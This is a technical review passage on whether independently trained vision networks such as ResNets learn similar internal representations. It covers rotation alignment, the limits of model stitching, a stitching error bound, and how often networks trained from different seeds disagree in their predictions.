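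Alignment also depends on the test images. For the networks trained on ImageNet, Kapoor and colleagues recomputed the rotation score on 17 altered sets of images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Early layers stayed about as similar across seeds as they were on ordinary photographs, but later layers became less similar, most of all on the sets where accuracy was lowest.

### Evidence from the last hidden layer and other architectures

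*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect agreement up to a rotation. If two networks produce the same outputs, and the layers after the cut hardly change the distances between images, then the distances at the cut must be nearly the same in both networks. Two sets of points with equal distances differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. The guarantee weakens as the later layers stretch or shrink distances more. Classifiers pull images of the same class together, so the guarantee may be weak for ResNets.

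Their measurements on two independently trained ResNet-18s follow the same pattern as Kapoor and colleagues' scores. They aligned the last hidden layers and divided the average remaining error by the diameter of the representation. The result was 0.382 with a reordering, 0.206 with a rotation and uniform rescaling, and 0.175 when any linear map was allowed. Rotation and rescaling removed 46% of the error that reordering left, and a general linear map removed only 15% of the remainder.

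Nelson and colleagues also applied independent component analysis to each network separately, rotating and rescaling its activations to make the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. Reordering the new coordinates to align the two networks gave an error of 0.312, achieving 40% of the improvement from the best rotation. The two networks therefore share some preferred directions that don't coincide with single channels.

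A linear map may also miss differences that stricter measures detect. *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 vision models trained on ImageNet. Measures based on distances between images or on single neurons separated the model families more clearly than linear prediction did. Many kinds of network share the information that a linear map can extract, so a linear match between two seeds of one ResNet is weaker evidence of a shared representation than a match up to a rotation.

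For ResNets of ordinary size, these results support at most the claim that corresponding layers approximately match up to a rotation on images like those used in training, and that early layers match more closely than late ones. A match up to a permutation is too strong a claim, although single channels line up more often than chance would predict. Someone who finds a curve detector in an early channel of one ResNet has a fair chance of finding a similar channel in another. For a feature deep in the network, it makes more sense to look for a direction that combines several channels. The measurements come mostly from networks with 18 to 50 layers, so even the rotation claim remains untested for ResNets with a block structure.

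## What a successful stitch does not prove

A low stitching penalty means the top model can classify images from the bottom model's activations after a small map adjusts them. Bansal and colleagues took this as evidence that separately trained networks learn similar representations. Later experiments produced equally low penalties with layers from opposite ends of a network, networks that rely on different properties of the image, and even random noise.

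### Stitching a network to itself

Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different initializations, with an average accuracy of 93.6%. They stitched every block to every other block, both between networks and within each one. Within a network, we know which block should fit best at each position. If the output of block 3 goes back into its own place, the identity map leaves the network unchanged, so no other block should fit better there. If the output of block 8 replaces the output of block 1, the signal goes through blocks 2 to 8 a second time.

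Each map started from the least-squares solution on 100 training images and was then trained for 30 passes with task loss matching. Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the later layers received activations like those they normally process. For each layer, they trained a ResNet-18 detector to classify the layer's normal activations and to separate them from those produced by unrelated images. The detector score below is the probability that the detector rates a stitched activation as more unusual than a normal one. A score of 0.5 means the detector doesn't distinguish the two, and a score of 1 means it separates them completely.

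| Output of | In place of the output of | Accuracy relative to the original network | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | Block 1 | 100% | 0.55 |
| Block 6 | Block 6 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Block 5 | Block 3 | 99% | 0.75 |
| Block 8 | Block 4 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Block 8 | Block 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Block 4 | Block 8 | 70% | 0.95 |
| Block 1 | Block 8 | 40% | 0.98 |

Repeating blocks barely hurts performance, while skipping them hurts it a lot, the same asymmetry that Hernandez and colleagues found. But when block 8 replaces block 1, the later layers receive activations unlike any that block 1 produces. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that task loss matching tends to find unusual activations that happen to produce the right answer.

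The block 6 result is the most telling because the map began as the identity, which was already a perfect match. Training on the classification loss still changed the map so that it produced activations the detector could usually recognize as abnormal. Task loss matching can therefore move away from the natural match between two layers even when it starts there.

Differences in grid size don't explain the pattern. Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet whose grids are all the same size, and distant layers still stitched well with abnormal activations. However, the detector score doesn't measure how far the activations have moved. A detector this powerful might perfectly separate two sets of activations that differ by a small but consistent amount.

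### Direct matching and CKA

Balogh and Jelasity then ran the layer-identification test that Kornblith and colleagues used for CKA, along with the easier version within one network. They repeated both tests on ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer with 12 blocks. Direct matching can be scored by the accuracy of the stitched network and by the error that remains between the mapped activations and the top model's own activations.

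| Measure | ResNet-18, same network | ResNet-18, different seeds | ViT-Ti, same network | ViT-Ti, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 35.3% | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching (accuracy) | 100% | 66.4% | 100% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching (remaining error) | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96.1% | 100% | 34.8% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 100% | 19.2% | 100% | 18.3% |
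| Projection-weighted CCA | 100% | 12.5% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Between ResNet-18s from different seeds, task loss matching found the corresponding block only 35.3% of the time, because stitching accuracy reaches its ceiling too easily to tell layers apart. In the self-stitching experiment, block 8 reached 100% of the original accuracy, after rounding, in all eight positions. When so many scores are nearly tied, a few test images determine which is highest, so a corresponding block can score well without ranking first.

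CKA did best between seeds, and the error left after direct matching did almost as well. The low Procrustes score is surprising, since Ding and colleagues had recommended it. But Balogh and Jelasity treated every grid position as a separate example for Procrustes and CCA, and flattened each image into one row for CKA, so the measures weren't applied to the data in quite the same way.

Direct matching can detect lost information better than CKA. Following Ding and colleagues, Balogh and Jelasity removed components from the last four blocks and checked whether each measure's distance grew as a linear probe became less accurate. On CIFAR-10 ResNets, the rank correlation was 0.92 for the accuracy of direct matching and 0.72 for CKA. On ImageNet ResNets, the two were nearly equal, at 0.91 and 0.90. A second test checked whether layers with similar probe accuracy were also close to each other,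 and the two measures tied at 0.97 on CIFAR-10. The remaining error, which had identified layers well on CIFAR-10, showed no significant correlation in this second test on ImageNet ResNets.

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching because, when it gives high accuracy, the detector also classifies the mapped activations as normal. A failure of direct matching is harder to interpret, because the errors may lie in channels that the top model does not use. They still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are *not* compatible, because it optimizes the mapping for the combined network's performance on the task.

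### Networks that use different cues

Abnormal activations wouldn't matter much if the bottom model still had to supply the information that the top model uses. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that it doesn't have to. One of their constructions uses MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and has four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 to recognize digits in greyscale images. This is the top model, and it reaches 99.0% accuracy.
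2. Train another ResNet-18 to recognize ten colours, using plain patches with no digit in them. This is the bottom model.
3. Pair each colour with a digit, for example red with 0 and green with 1. Freeze both networks and train a 1×1 stitching layer on the coloured patches, with the paired digits as the correct answers.
4. Test the stitched network on coloured patches.

The stitched network, with the colour network at the bottom and the digit network on top, reached 100% accuracy on the colour patches at all five cuts. Measured against the digit network's accuracy on its own digits, the stitching penalty is −1 point, so the colour network's layers would count as better than the digit network's own. But the patches contain no shapes, so none of the colour network's layers could have passed on any information about digits.

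A linear map can do this because the bottom model sorts its images into clusters. Suppose each network has two channels at the cut. Red patches produce (3, 0) in the bottom model and green patches (0, 2), while the top model's typical activations are (1, 4) for a 0 and (5, 1) for a 1. The map

M = [ 1/3  4/3 ; 5/2  1/2 ]

sends (3, 0) to (1, 4) and (0, 2) to (5, 1), so red patches come out as 0 and green ones as 1. The same calculation works for ten classes if the ten cluster centres are linearly independent, and ResNet-18 has at least 64 channels at every cut. The pairing is arbitrary, and swapping the two rows of targets would turn red into 1 just as easily.

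When the networks are stitched at an early layer, a plain patch gives nearly the same activations at every position, and a 1×1 convolution can only turn one uniform grid of activations into another. The digit network must therefore be classifying uniform grids as digits, although no image of a digit produces activations like these. This is an extreme case of the abnormal activations that Balogh and Jelasity detected.

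Smith and colleagues also replaced the bottom model with synthetic data. They drew a random vector for each of the ten digit classes and made 6,000 noisy copies of each vector. These copies stitched perfectly to a digit network, but accuracy fell when they were spread further from their centres so that the clusters overlapped. In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, particularly at later cuts.

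In larger networks, the success of stitching depended strongly on where the networks were cut, as the table shows for ResNet-50s. The birdsong network classifies pictures of sound recordings, and the bottom model stitched to it is an ordinary ImageNet network shown images from ten ImageNet classes. The bottom model in the last column was trained on a version of ImageNet in which the class can no longer be identified from local texture.

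| Cut | Clustered noise into ImageNet network | ImageNet network into birdsong network | Texture-free network into ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 4.8% | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| Before block 2 | 4.1% | 19.0% | 11.2% |
| Before block 3 | 96.6% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| Before block 4 | 100% | 46.2% | 30.3% |
| Before block 5 | 100% | 75.6% | 45.5% |
| Before the classifier | 100% | 88.4% | 49.2% |
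| Top model on its own task | 76.1% | 78.0% | 76.1% |

So some stitches fail. The texture-free network never reached the ImageNet network's accuracy, and Smith and colleagues suggest that it didn't separate its classes well enough. The birdsong result also improves towards the end of the network, where a trained classifier has already grouped its images by class. The noise is clustered from the start, so it can be stitched much earlier in the network.

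Most of these experiments train the stitching layer on a task that the top model never learned, which Bansal and colleagues didn't do. In one experiment closer to their procedure, Smith and colleagues trained one network on coloured digits where only the colour predicted the label, and another where only the digit did. They then stitched the two on images where colour and digit always indicated the same label, a task that both networks could already do. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network at every cut. But the colour network may have passed on some information about shape, so they then removed the digits altogether.

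The experiments show that a successful stitch can't establish that two networks rely on the same information. For example, one ResNet might recognize planes mainly by the sky and another by the wings, and stitching the two could still give a low penalty. The experiments don't show that networks differing only in seed actually rely on different information.

### What an untrained network can rule out

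One way to measure how much the stitching map learns by itself is to stitch from an untrained bottom model. Bansal and colleagues did this and found high penalties at late cuts. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) suggests the same control.

But this control doesn't address Smith and colleagues' objection, because an untrained network hasn't sorted its images into classes and their colour network has. A better control would be a trained bottom model that is known to use a different cue. A linear probe on the bottom model would also help. If a probe at some layer is already 93% accurate, a stitched network can reach 93% as long as the top model assigns ten regions of its feature space to the ten classes. If the probe reaches only 70% and the stitched network 93%, the top model's layers must be helping to classify images that the probe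 gets wrong. In ResNets without a block structure, probe accuracy rises steadily with depth, so stitches in the middle of the network should be more informative than those near the end.

### Imitating the top model's later layers

Another reply is to change what the map has to achieve. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, an earlier version of their paper on invariance-aware stitching, fit the map so that the stitched network reproduces the top model's activations at the cut and at every later stitching point. If gₗ(x) is the top model's activation at layer l for image x, and hₗ(x) is the stitched network's, the map minimizes

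Σₗ Cₗ · ‖hₗ(x) − gₗ(x)‖ / ‖gₗ(x)‖

The sum runs from the cut to the last hidden layer, and the weights Cₗ are equal by default. The first term alone is direct matching, apart from the scaling. The later terms also account for how the top model changes an error. An error that its layers remove disappears from these terms, and one that they amplify counts several times. The objective doesn't use the labels or the final class scores.

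They tested it in cases where a trustworthy method shouldn't find much. Two ordinary ResNet-18s had accuracies of 94.5% and 94.0% on normal CIFAR-10 images and 0% on adversarial ones, which contain tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. When Athanasiadis and colleagues trained the stitching layer on adversarial images with task loss matching, the stitched network gained a resistance that neither original had and lost accuracy on normal images. The new objective and direct matching didn't produce this effect. (They fitted direct matching on the whole training set, since they argue that Balogh and Jelasity's 100 images put it at a disadvantage.)

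A further experiment fitted the map on images from only some of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Between two networks trained on CIFAR-10, direct matching, the new objective and imitation of the top model's class probabilities did comparably well once the map was fitted on more than one class. Task loss matching with the correct labels did consistently worse. A map that had learned only where to send planes and cars would not be expected to send cats to the right place, so the first three methods' success is good evidence that separately trained ResNets share more structure than ten separable clusters.

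Under the new objective, late layers could still replace much earlier ones, but not the reverse, so training on labels can't be the only cause of this one-sided pattern. This fits Hernandez and colleagues' suggestion that late layers retain enough information for the stitching layer to pass on.

### Images the bottom model can't tell apart

However, imitating the later layers wasn't enough. In the later version of the paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues added small coloured markers to the training images, with a different marker for each class. Neither network had seen these markers before. With ordinary training images, all the fitting methods, including the new objective, could use the markers to some extent.

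They therefore change the images as well. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until the bottom model's activation at the cut nearly matches its activation for x. The result, x′, may look nothing like x. They then fit the map on these generated images, so that the stitched network imitates the top model's response to x′, and test the stitched network on ordinary images.

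Suppose the top model uses background colour and the bottom model ignores it. Then x′ can have any background colour, and the bottom model's activations can't predict how the top model will respond to x′. The map can't succeed, and agreement on ordinary images is low. If both networks ignore the same things, they respond to x′ much as they do to x, and the map works. The target has to be the top model's own response, because a label would be the same for x and x′. With labels as the target, the method behaved much like ordinary stitching.

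In a check that stitched networks to identical copies of themselves, using x for one half and x′ for the other, direct matching recovered almost perfect agreement. The invariance-aware method largely stopped the map from using the markers. It also gave lower agreement than ordinary stitching for networks that relied on different information, and for ordinary networks paired with networks trained to resist adversarial images.

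Ordinary stitching relied on the markers much less when both networks had learned CIFAR-10 from different seeds than when they had learned different tasks, so a map between two seeds is less open to this kind of error. However, pairs of adversarially trained networks agreed more than any other pairing, including two ordinary networks, and ordinary stitching had missed this difference. Two ordinary networks trained from different seeds therefore seem to ignore partly different changes to an image, even when their layers stitch well.

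There is no ground truth to check the method against, a limitation Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge for their experiments in general. The generated images are also very different from ordinary photographs, so two networks could respond differently to them but similarly to real images. Low agreement is a sign that the networks differ on some inputs, but not necessarily on the images that matter for CIFAR-10.

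### A bound on the stitching error

Insulla and colleagues prove that sufficiently similar layers must stitch well. Let R₂ be the top model's own error and Ã the average squared error left after the best linear map from the bottom model's activations to the top model's. Then the lowest possible stitching error R satisfies

R ≤ R₂ + κ²Ã + 2κ√(Ã R₂)

The right-hand side is a perfect square, so this is the same as √R ≤ √R₂ + κ√Ã. Changing the input to the top model's remaining layers by some distance changes their output by at most κ times that distance.

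The proof bounds the harm that errors in the least-squares map can do. Those errors have an average squared size of Ã at the cut, and the later layers can multiply this by at most κ². The theorem assumes that error is measured as the squared difference between the output and the target, that the stitching map is linear, that κ is finite, and that the averages are taken over all possible images instead of a sample. It therefore doesn't directly bound the share of test images that a stitched ResNet misclassifies.

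For example, if R₂ is 0.04, Ã is 0.01 and κ is 1, the bound is (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. If κ is 10, the bound is (0.2 + 1)² = 1.44, which is worse than assigning equal probability to ten classes (0.9). In a deep network, κ could be as high as 2⁸ = 256 if each of eight remaining blocks can double a difference. The theorem explains why similar layers can be stitched, but it probably can't predict the penalty of stitching a real ResNet.

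The link to kernel alignment comes from Ã, the top model's total variance minus the part that the bottom model can predict linearly. Ã weights each match between two principal components by the top model's variance. CKA weights it by the variances of both networks, so a high CKA score doesn't guarantee a small Ã. In the earlier example, where two layers share only the larger of their two components, CKA is 0.99 but Ã is 1, and the later layers may depend on the missing component.

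The theorem shows that similar representations stitch well, but as Insulla and colleagues point out, a successful stitch doesn't imply that the representations are similar. In the earlier example with one dominant component of variance 90 and ten shared components of variance 1, Ã is 90, so the bound is almost uninformative. The stitch could still succeed if the top model doesn't need its dominant component.

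They also prove that when only a linear layer W₂ of the top model remains after the cut, there is usually a stitching matrix S for which W₂S = W₁, where W₁ is the bottom model's own final layer. With that S, the stitched network computes exactly what the bottom model computes, whatever the top model had learned. In a ResNet, only an average over the grid and a linear classifier follow the last block, so a good stitch after that block is weak evidence that the two models are compatible.

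### What remains of the seed and width results

The objections affect the earlier stitching results differently.

| Earlier result | If stitched activations may be abnormal | If the networks may use different cues |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty between seeds at early cuts | Stands, since the activations look normal | Weak evidence, since untrained layers also work |
| Low penalty between seeds at late cuts | Shows compatibility only | Shows little beyond separated classes |
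| Early layers can't replace late ones | Stands | Stands |
| Late layers can replace early ones | Shows compatibility only | Shows that enough information about the class remains |
| Wide networks improve narrow ones | Not tested | Shows that the features are useful, not that they are the same |

For networks trained from different seeds, the first column depends on Balogh and Jelasity's finding that task loss matching produced normal activations when it joined corresponding early layers of two ResNet-18s, but abnormal activations when it joined layers near the end. The claim that late layers match therefore needs other evidence. Some comes from stitching with direct matching or with maps fitted on a few classes, and some comes from other methods, such as Kapoor and colleagues' rotation scores.

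In the width experiments, Bansal and colleagues treat a negative penalty as a sign of better features, but Smith and colleagues found cases where each of two networks appeared to improve the other at some cuts. They even improved a network by stitching it to itself. Those gains came from training the map on images with an additional cue. Bansal and colleagues' networks all learned the same task, and only the wide ones helped, so their results don't show two networks each improving the other. Narrow ResNets can probably still use a wide network's features, but the gain alone can't show that these are better versions of the narrow network's own. Csiszárik and colleagues' finding that stitching improves from 1× to 4× width is also inconclusive, because a wider stitching layer has more ways to find unusual activations that work.

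No one has tested any of these objections on very large ResNets, where the detector might give misleading results. If two ResNet-164s differed only in their dominant components, the detector could flag the affected images as abnormal even though the features needed for classification match. Running the detector with and without the dominant images would distinguish this harmless difference from the kind Balogh and Jelasity describe.

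## Do networks of different seeds and shapes make the same mistakes?

Comparing networks' predictions is a way to check claims about their hidden layers without CKA or a stitching layer. If two networks computed the same thing at every layer, they would misclassify the same images. But the mistakes differ between networks of different shapes, even when their accuracies match, and between two seeds of the same shape. On ordinary test images, though, the differences between seeds seem mostly due to chance.

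### Wide and deep networks on the same images

Nguyen and colleagues trained 200 networks of each shape on CIFAR-10 to compare their predictions. Average accuracy was 94.09% for ResNet-62 (1×) and 94.08% for ResNet-14 (2×), a difference well within chance. They then calculated what share of 100 networks of each shape classified each test image correctly.

Some images would show a gap between two groups of networks even if shape made no difference. Suppose every network has a 50% chance of getting a certain image right. The number of networks in a group of 100 that get it right has a standard deviation of 5, and the difference between two groups has a standard deviation of about 7. A gap of 14 points or more would appear by chance about one time in 20, and there are 10,000 test images. So Nguyen and colleagues also compared two groups of 100 networks with the same shape. The gaps between different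 shapes were much larger than the gaps between these two groups, so width and depth do affect which images a network gets wrong.

They used one set of networks to choose the images with the largest gaps and another to measure those gaps. With a single set, they would have picked some images only because of chance variation between runs.

Networks with more similar shapes made more similar predictions. As networks got wider or deeper, accuracy rose most on images that smaller networks often, but not always, classified correctly. But larger networks did worse on some images.

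The layers of wide and deep networks can therefore match on CKA while the networks still make consistently different mistakes.

### Scenes and consumer goods

Nguyen and colleagues compared two ImageNet architectures made by changing only the third stage of ResNet-50. One had 17 blocks in that stage instead of six, making it a ResNet-83, and the other kept six blocks but made them 2.8 times as wide. The deeper network averaged 78.00% accuracy and the wider one 77.97%, a difference that is barely statistically significant.

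Accuracy differed significantly between the two shapes in 419 of the 1,000 classes, while chance alone would produce about 50. But a comparison of this many networks can detect very small differences. To find out how much the class matters, Nguyen and colleagues fitted three statistical models that predict whether a network classifies an image correctly:

- Model A gives each image its own difficulty and lets the network's shape shift all images alike.
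- Model B lets the effect of shape differ between classes.
- Model C lets it differ between individual images.

If V is the average squared error of each model's predictions, the share of the image-level difference that class explains is

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A − V_C) = 0.11

Class explains only 11% of the difference between wide and deep networks. Most of the difference is between images of the same class, with wide networks doing better on some and deep networks on others. The true share explained by class is probably somewhat higher, because model C also fits chance differences between the particular networks in each group, which makes the denominator too large.

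Three of the five classes that most favoured the wide networks were scenes: seashore, library and bookshop.

| Group of classes | Number of classes | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures and geological formations | 68 | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Consumer goods | 62 | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Dogs | 118 | 81.6% | 81.6% |

ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the wide networks' advantage on scenes is about ten of 3,400 images, and the deep networks' advantage on consumer goods is about nine of 3,100. Nguyen and colleagues measured these gaps on networks they hadn't used to choose the groups of classes. On the networks they had used, the gap for consumer goods was 0.4 points instead of 0.3. The differences seem real, but they are too small to show that wide networks learn scenes and deep ones learn objects.

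### How often two seeds disagree

Two networks disagree on an image if they assign it to different classes, even if both are wrong. The table shows the average disagreement between two networks of the same architecture.

| Networks | Different seeds | Same seed, one initial weight slightly changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | 10.7% | 10.6% |
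| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 (Jordan) | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (Summers and Dinneen) | 20.7% | 20.6% |

The two columns are nearly equal because training amplifies any tiny difference. Summers and Dinneen found a similar pattern in hidden layers when they compared ResNet-14s with CKA. The scores between networks depended far more on the layer than on which source of randomness varied.

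*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) points out that two equally accurate networks can disagree on anywhere from no images to twice their error rate. If each misclassifies 6% of images, they disagree on none when their mistakes are identical, and on 12% when their mistakes are on entirely separate images. In practice, disagreement is close to the error rate. For ResNet-18s trained on the same images from different seeds, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

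This implies that networks trained from different seeds get many of the same images wrong. If two networks each have 6% error and disagree on 6% of images, they must both get at least 3% of images wrong, which is half of each network's mistakes. If the mistakes fell on images at random, only 6% of each network's mistakes would overlap with the other's. By the same arithmetic, the ImageNet ResNet-18s, which have 71.9% accuracy and disagree on 20.7% of images, share at least 63% of their mistakes.

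Jiang and colleagues trace the match between disagreement and error to a property called calibration. Suppose 70% of seeds label a certain group of images "cat" and 30% label them "dog". The seeds are calibrated if 70% of those images really are cats and 30% are dogs. Two random seeds then disagree with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

A network trained from a random seed is wrong if it labels a cat "dog" or a dog "cat", which has the same probability. Jiang and colleagues prove the general result and find that groups of trained networks are roughly calibrated, but they don't prove why.

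Networks trained from different seeds make some different mistakes, so averaging their predictions can improve accuracy, whereas averaging identical networks would not. When Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of two networks trained from different seeds, accuracy rose by 1.8 points for ResNet-14, 0.75 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

### Lasting differences or chance

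Networks trained from different seeds could disagree because they have different strengths. One might be reliably worse at birds, for example. Alternatively, chance could decide each doubtful image separately in each run, like a coin toss weighted by how hard that image is for every seed.

Jordan tested the second possibility on his 60,000 CIFAR-10 ResNets. After full training, 36.2% of them classified test image 776 correctly, and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed by more than 2 percentage points from what independence predicts.

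Independence also predicts how much accuracy should vary between runs. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, the variance of accuracy on n images is

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the CIFAR-10 test set, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The excess comes from real differences in quality between seeds, which have a standard deviation of about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points. On an unlimited supply of similar images, nearly all seeds would be equally accurate. This holds only after full training, since the real differences had a standard deviation of 0.52 points after four passes through the data.

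The test is less sensitive to specialized differences. Suppose half the seeds respond strongly to blue backgrounds and get 55% accuracy on certain difficult images as a result, while the other half get 45%. The share of seeds that get any two of these images right would be 25.25% instead of 25%, and this 0.25-point difference is far below Jordan's 2-point threshold. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference either if the other half did correspondingly better on other images. Jordan's results therefore rule out seeds that are better in general, and very strong links between particular images, but not moderate differences in what seeds are good at. His nine-layer networks are also much shallower than the ones in which Nguyen and colleagues found a block structure. Repeating the test on many ResNet-164s, with the images grouped by background colour, would show whether the dominant datapoints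 affect predictions.

The training recipe also affects how much networks' mistakes overlap. Jordan reduced accuracy to about 87.5% either by removing data augmentation (random changes to the training images) or by removing 80% of the training images. Accuracy varied 3.5 times as much between seeds without augmentation as it did with fewer images. The networks trained without augmentation also reached higher accuracy when many were combined, 91.2% against 89.8%, which suggests that their mistakes overlapped less.

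### Images unlike the training data

Networks trained from different seeds differ consistently on unfamiliar kinds of image. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy varied after removing the variation due to the particular test images used.

| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.03 points |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs collected in the same way) | 0.07 points |
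| ObjectNet | 0.18 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.18 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.26 points |

The last three sets are deliberately different from the training data. Among 50 seeds, the best and worst true accuracies on ImageNet-Sketch should on average be more than a percentage point apart. Seeds that did well on ImageNet-Sketch also tended to do well on ImageNet-R, which contains many drawings, though the link was weak. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch had no detectable link with accuracy on ObjectNet. This suggests that some seeds learn features that suit drawings better, a difference that doesn't show up on ordinary photographs. Kapoor and colleagues found that later layers match less well across seeds on altered images, which fits this explanation.

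Other measures of performance can vary far more across seeds than accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies certified robustness, which requires a proof that no small change to an image can alter the network's answer. Certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds, compared with 0.1% for the ImageNet accuracy of 50 ResNet-50s in an earlier study. How well a seed's result carried over from one test set to another also varied widely, so the paper doesn't conclude that robust seeds stay robust on new images.

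### From outputs back to hidden layers

If two networks classify an image differently, they must differ somewhere, but the disagreement doesn't show where or by how much. Their early layers could match perfectly, with only their final classifiers differing. If one network gives cat a probability of 51% and dog 49%, and the other gives the reverse, they disagree even though their activations may be almost the same. Two networks can therefore disagree on 5% of images and still have closely matching layers.

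Agreement is just as hard to interpret. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines what a network's output probabilities imply about its last hidden layer. If two networks give exactly the same probabilities for every image, their last hidden layers must be equal up to a linear map, provided that the activations and the classifier's weights both use every dimension of the layer. That requires more classes than neurons. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and even the thinnest ResNet-38 has 64 channels in its last hidden layer, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

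Nearly equal probabilities guarantee much less. The example below adapts the construction in Nielsen and colleagues' proof to four classes and a last hidden layer of two neurons.

| Class of image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Dog | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Ship | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Truck | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |

Each network's classifier multiplies these activations by a weight vector for each class. The vector has length 10 and points in the same direction as that class's activations. The correct class then scores 10, two others score 0 and the last scores −10, so both networks give the correct class a probability of about 99.99%. Their outputs differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01%. For a picture of a cat, A gives most of it to dog and truck, and B to ship and truck. But no linear map turns A's layer into B's. The activations for cat and ship add up to (0,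 0) in A, and any linear map would keep that sum at (0, 0), but in B they add up to (1, 1). With equal numbers of images per class, CKA between the two layers is only 0.5.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. Some of their CIFAR-10 networks performed similarly well but had quite different representations. Full probabilities are therefore more informative than predicted classes, and accuracy is the least informative.

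Agreement on training images is even weaker evidence. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained groups of 20 small convolutional networks without shortcuts on CIFAR-10, varying the initialization. With the correct labels, the networks made similar predictions on both training and test images. With random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training images but gave confident, conflicting answers on the test images. Networks with different seeds can therefore fit the same data with different functions. If networks trained on correct labels agree on new images, this is evidence that they have learned some of the same regularities, but not that they represent them in the same way.
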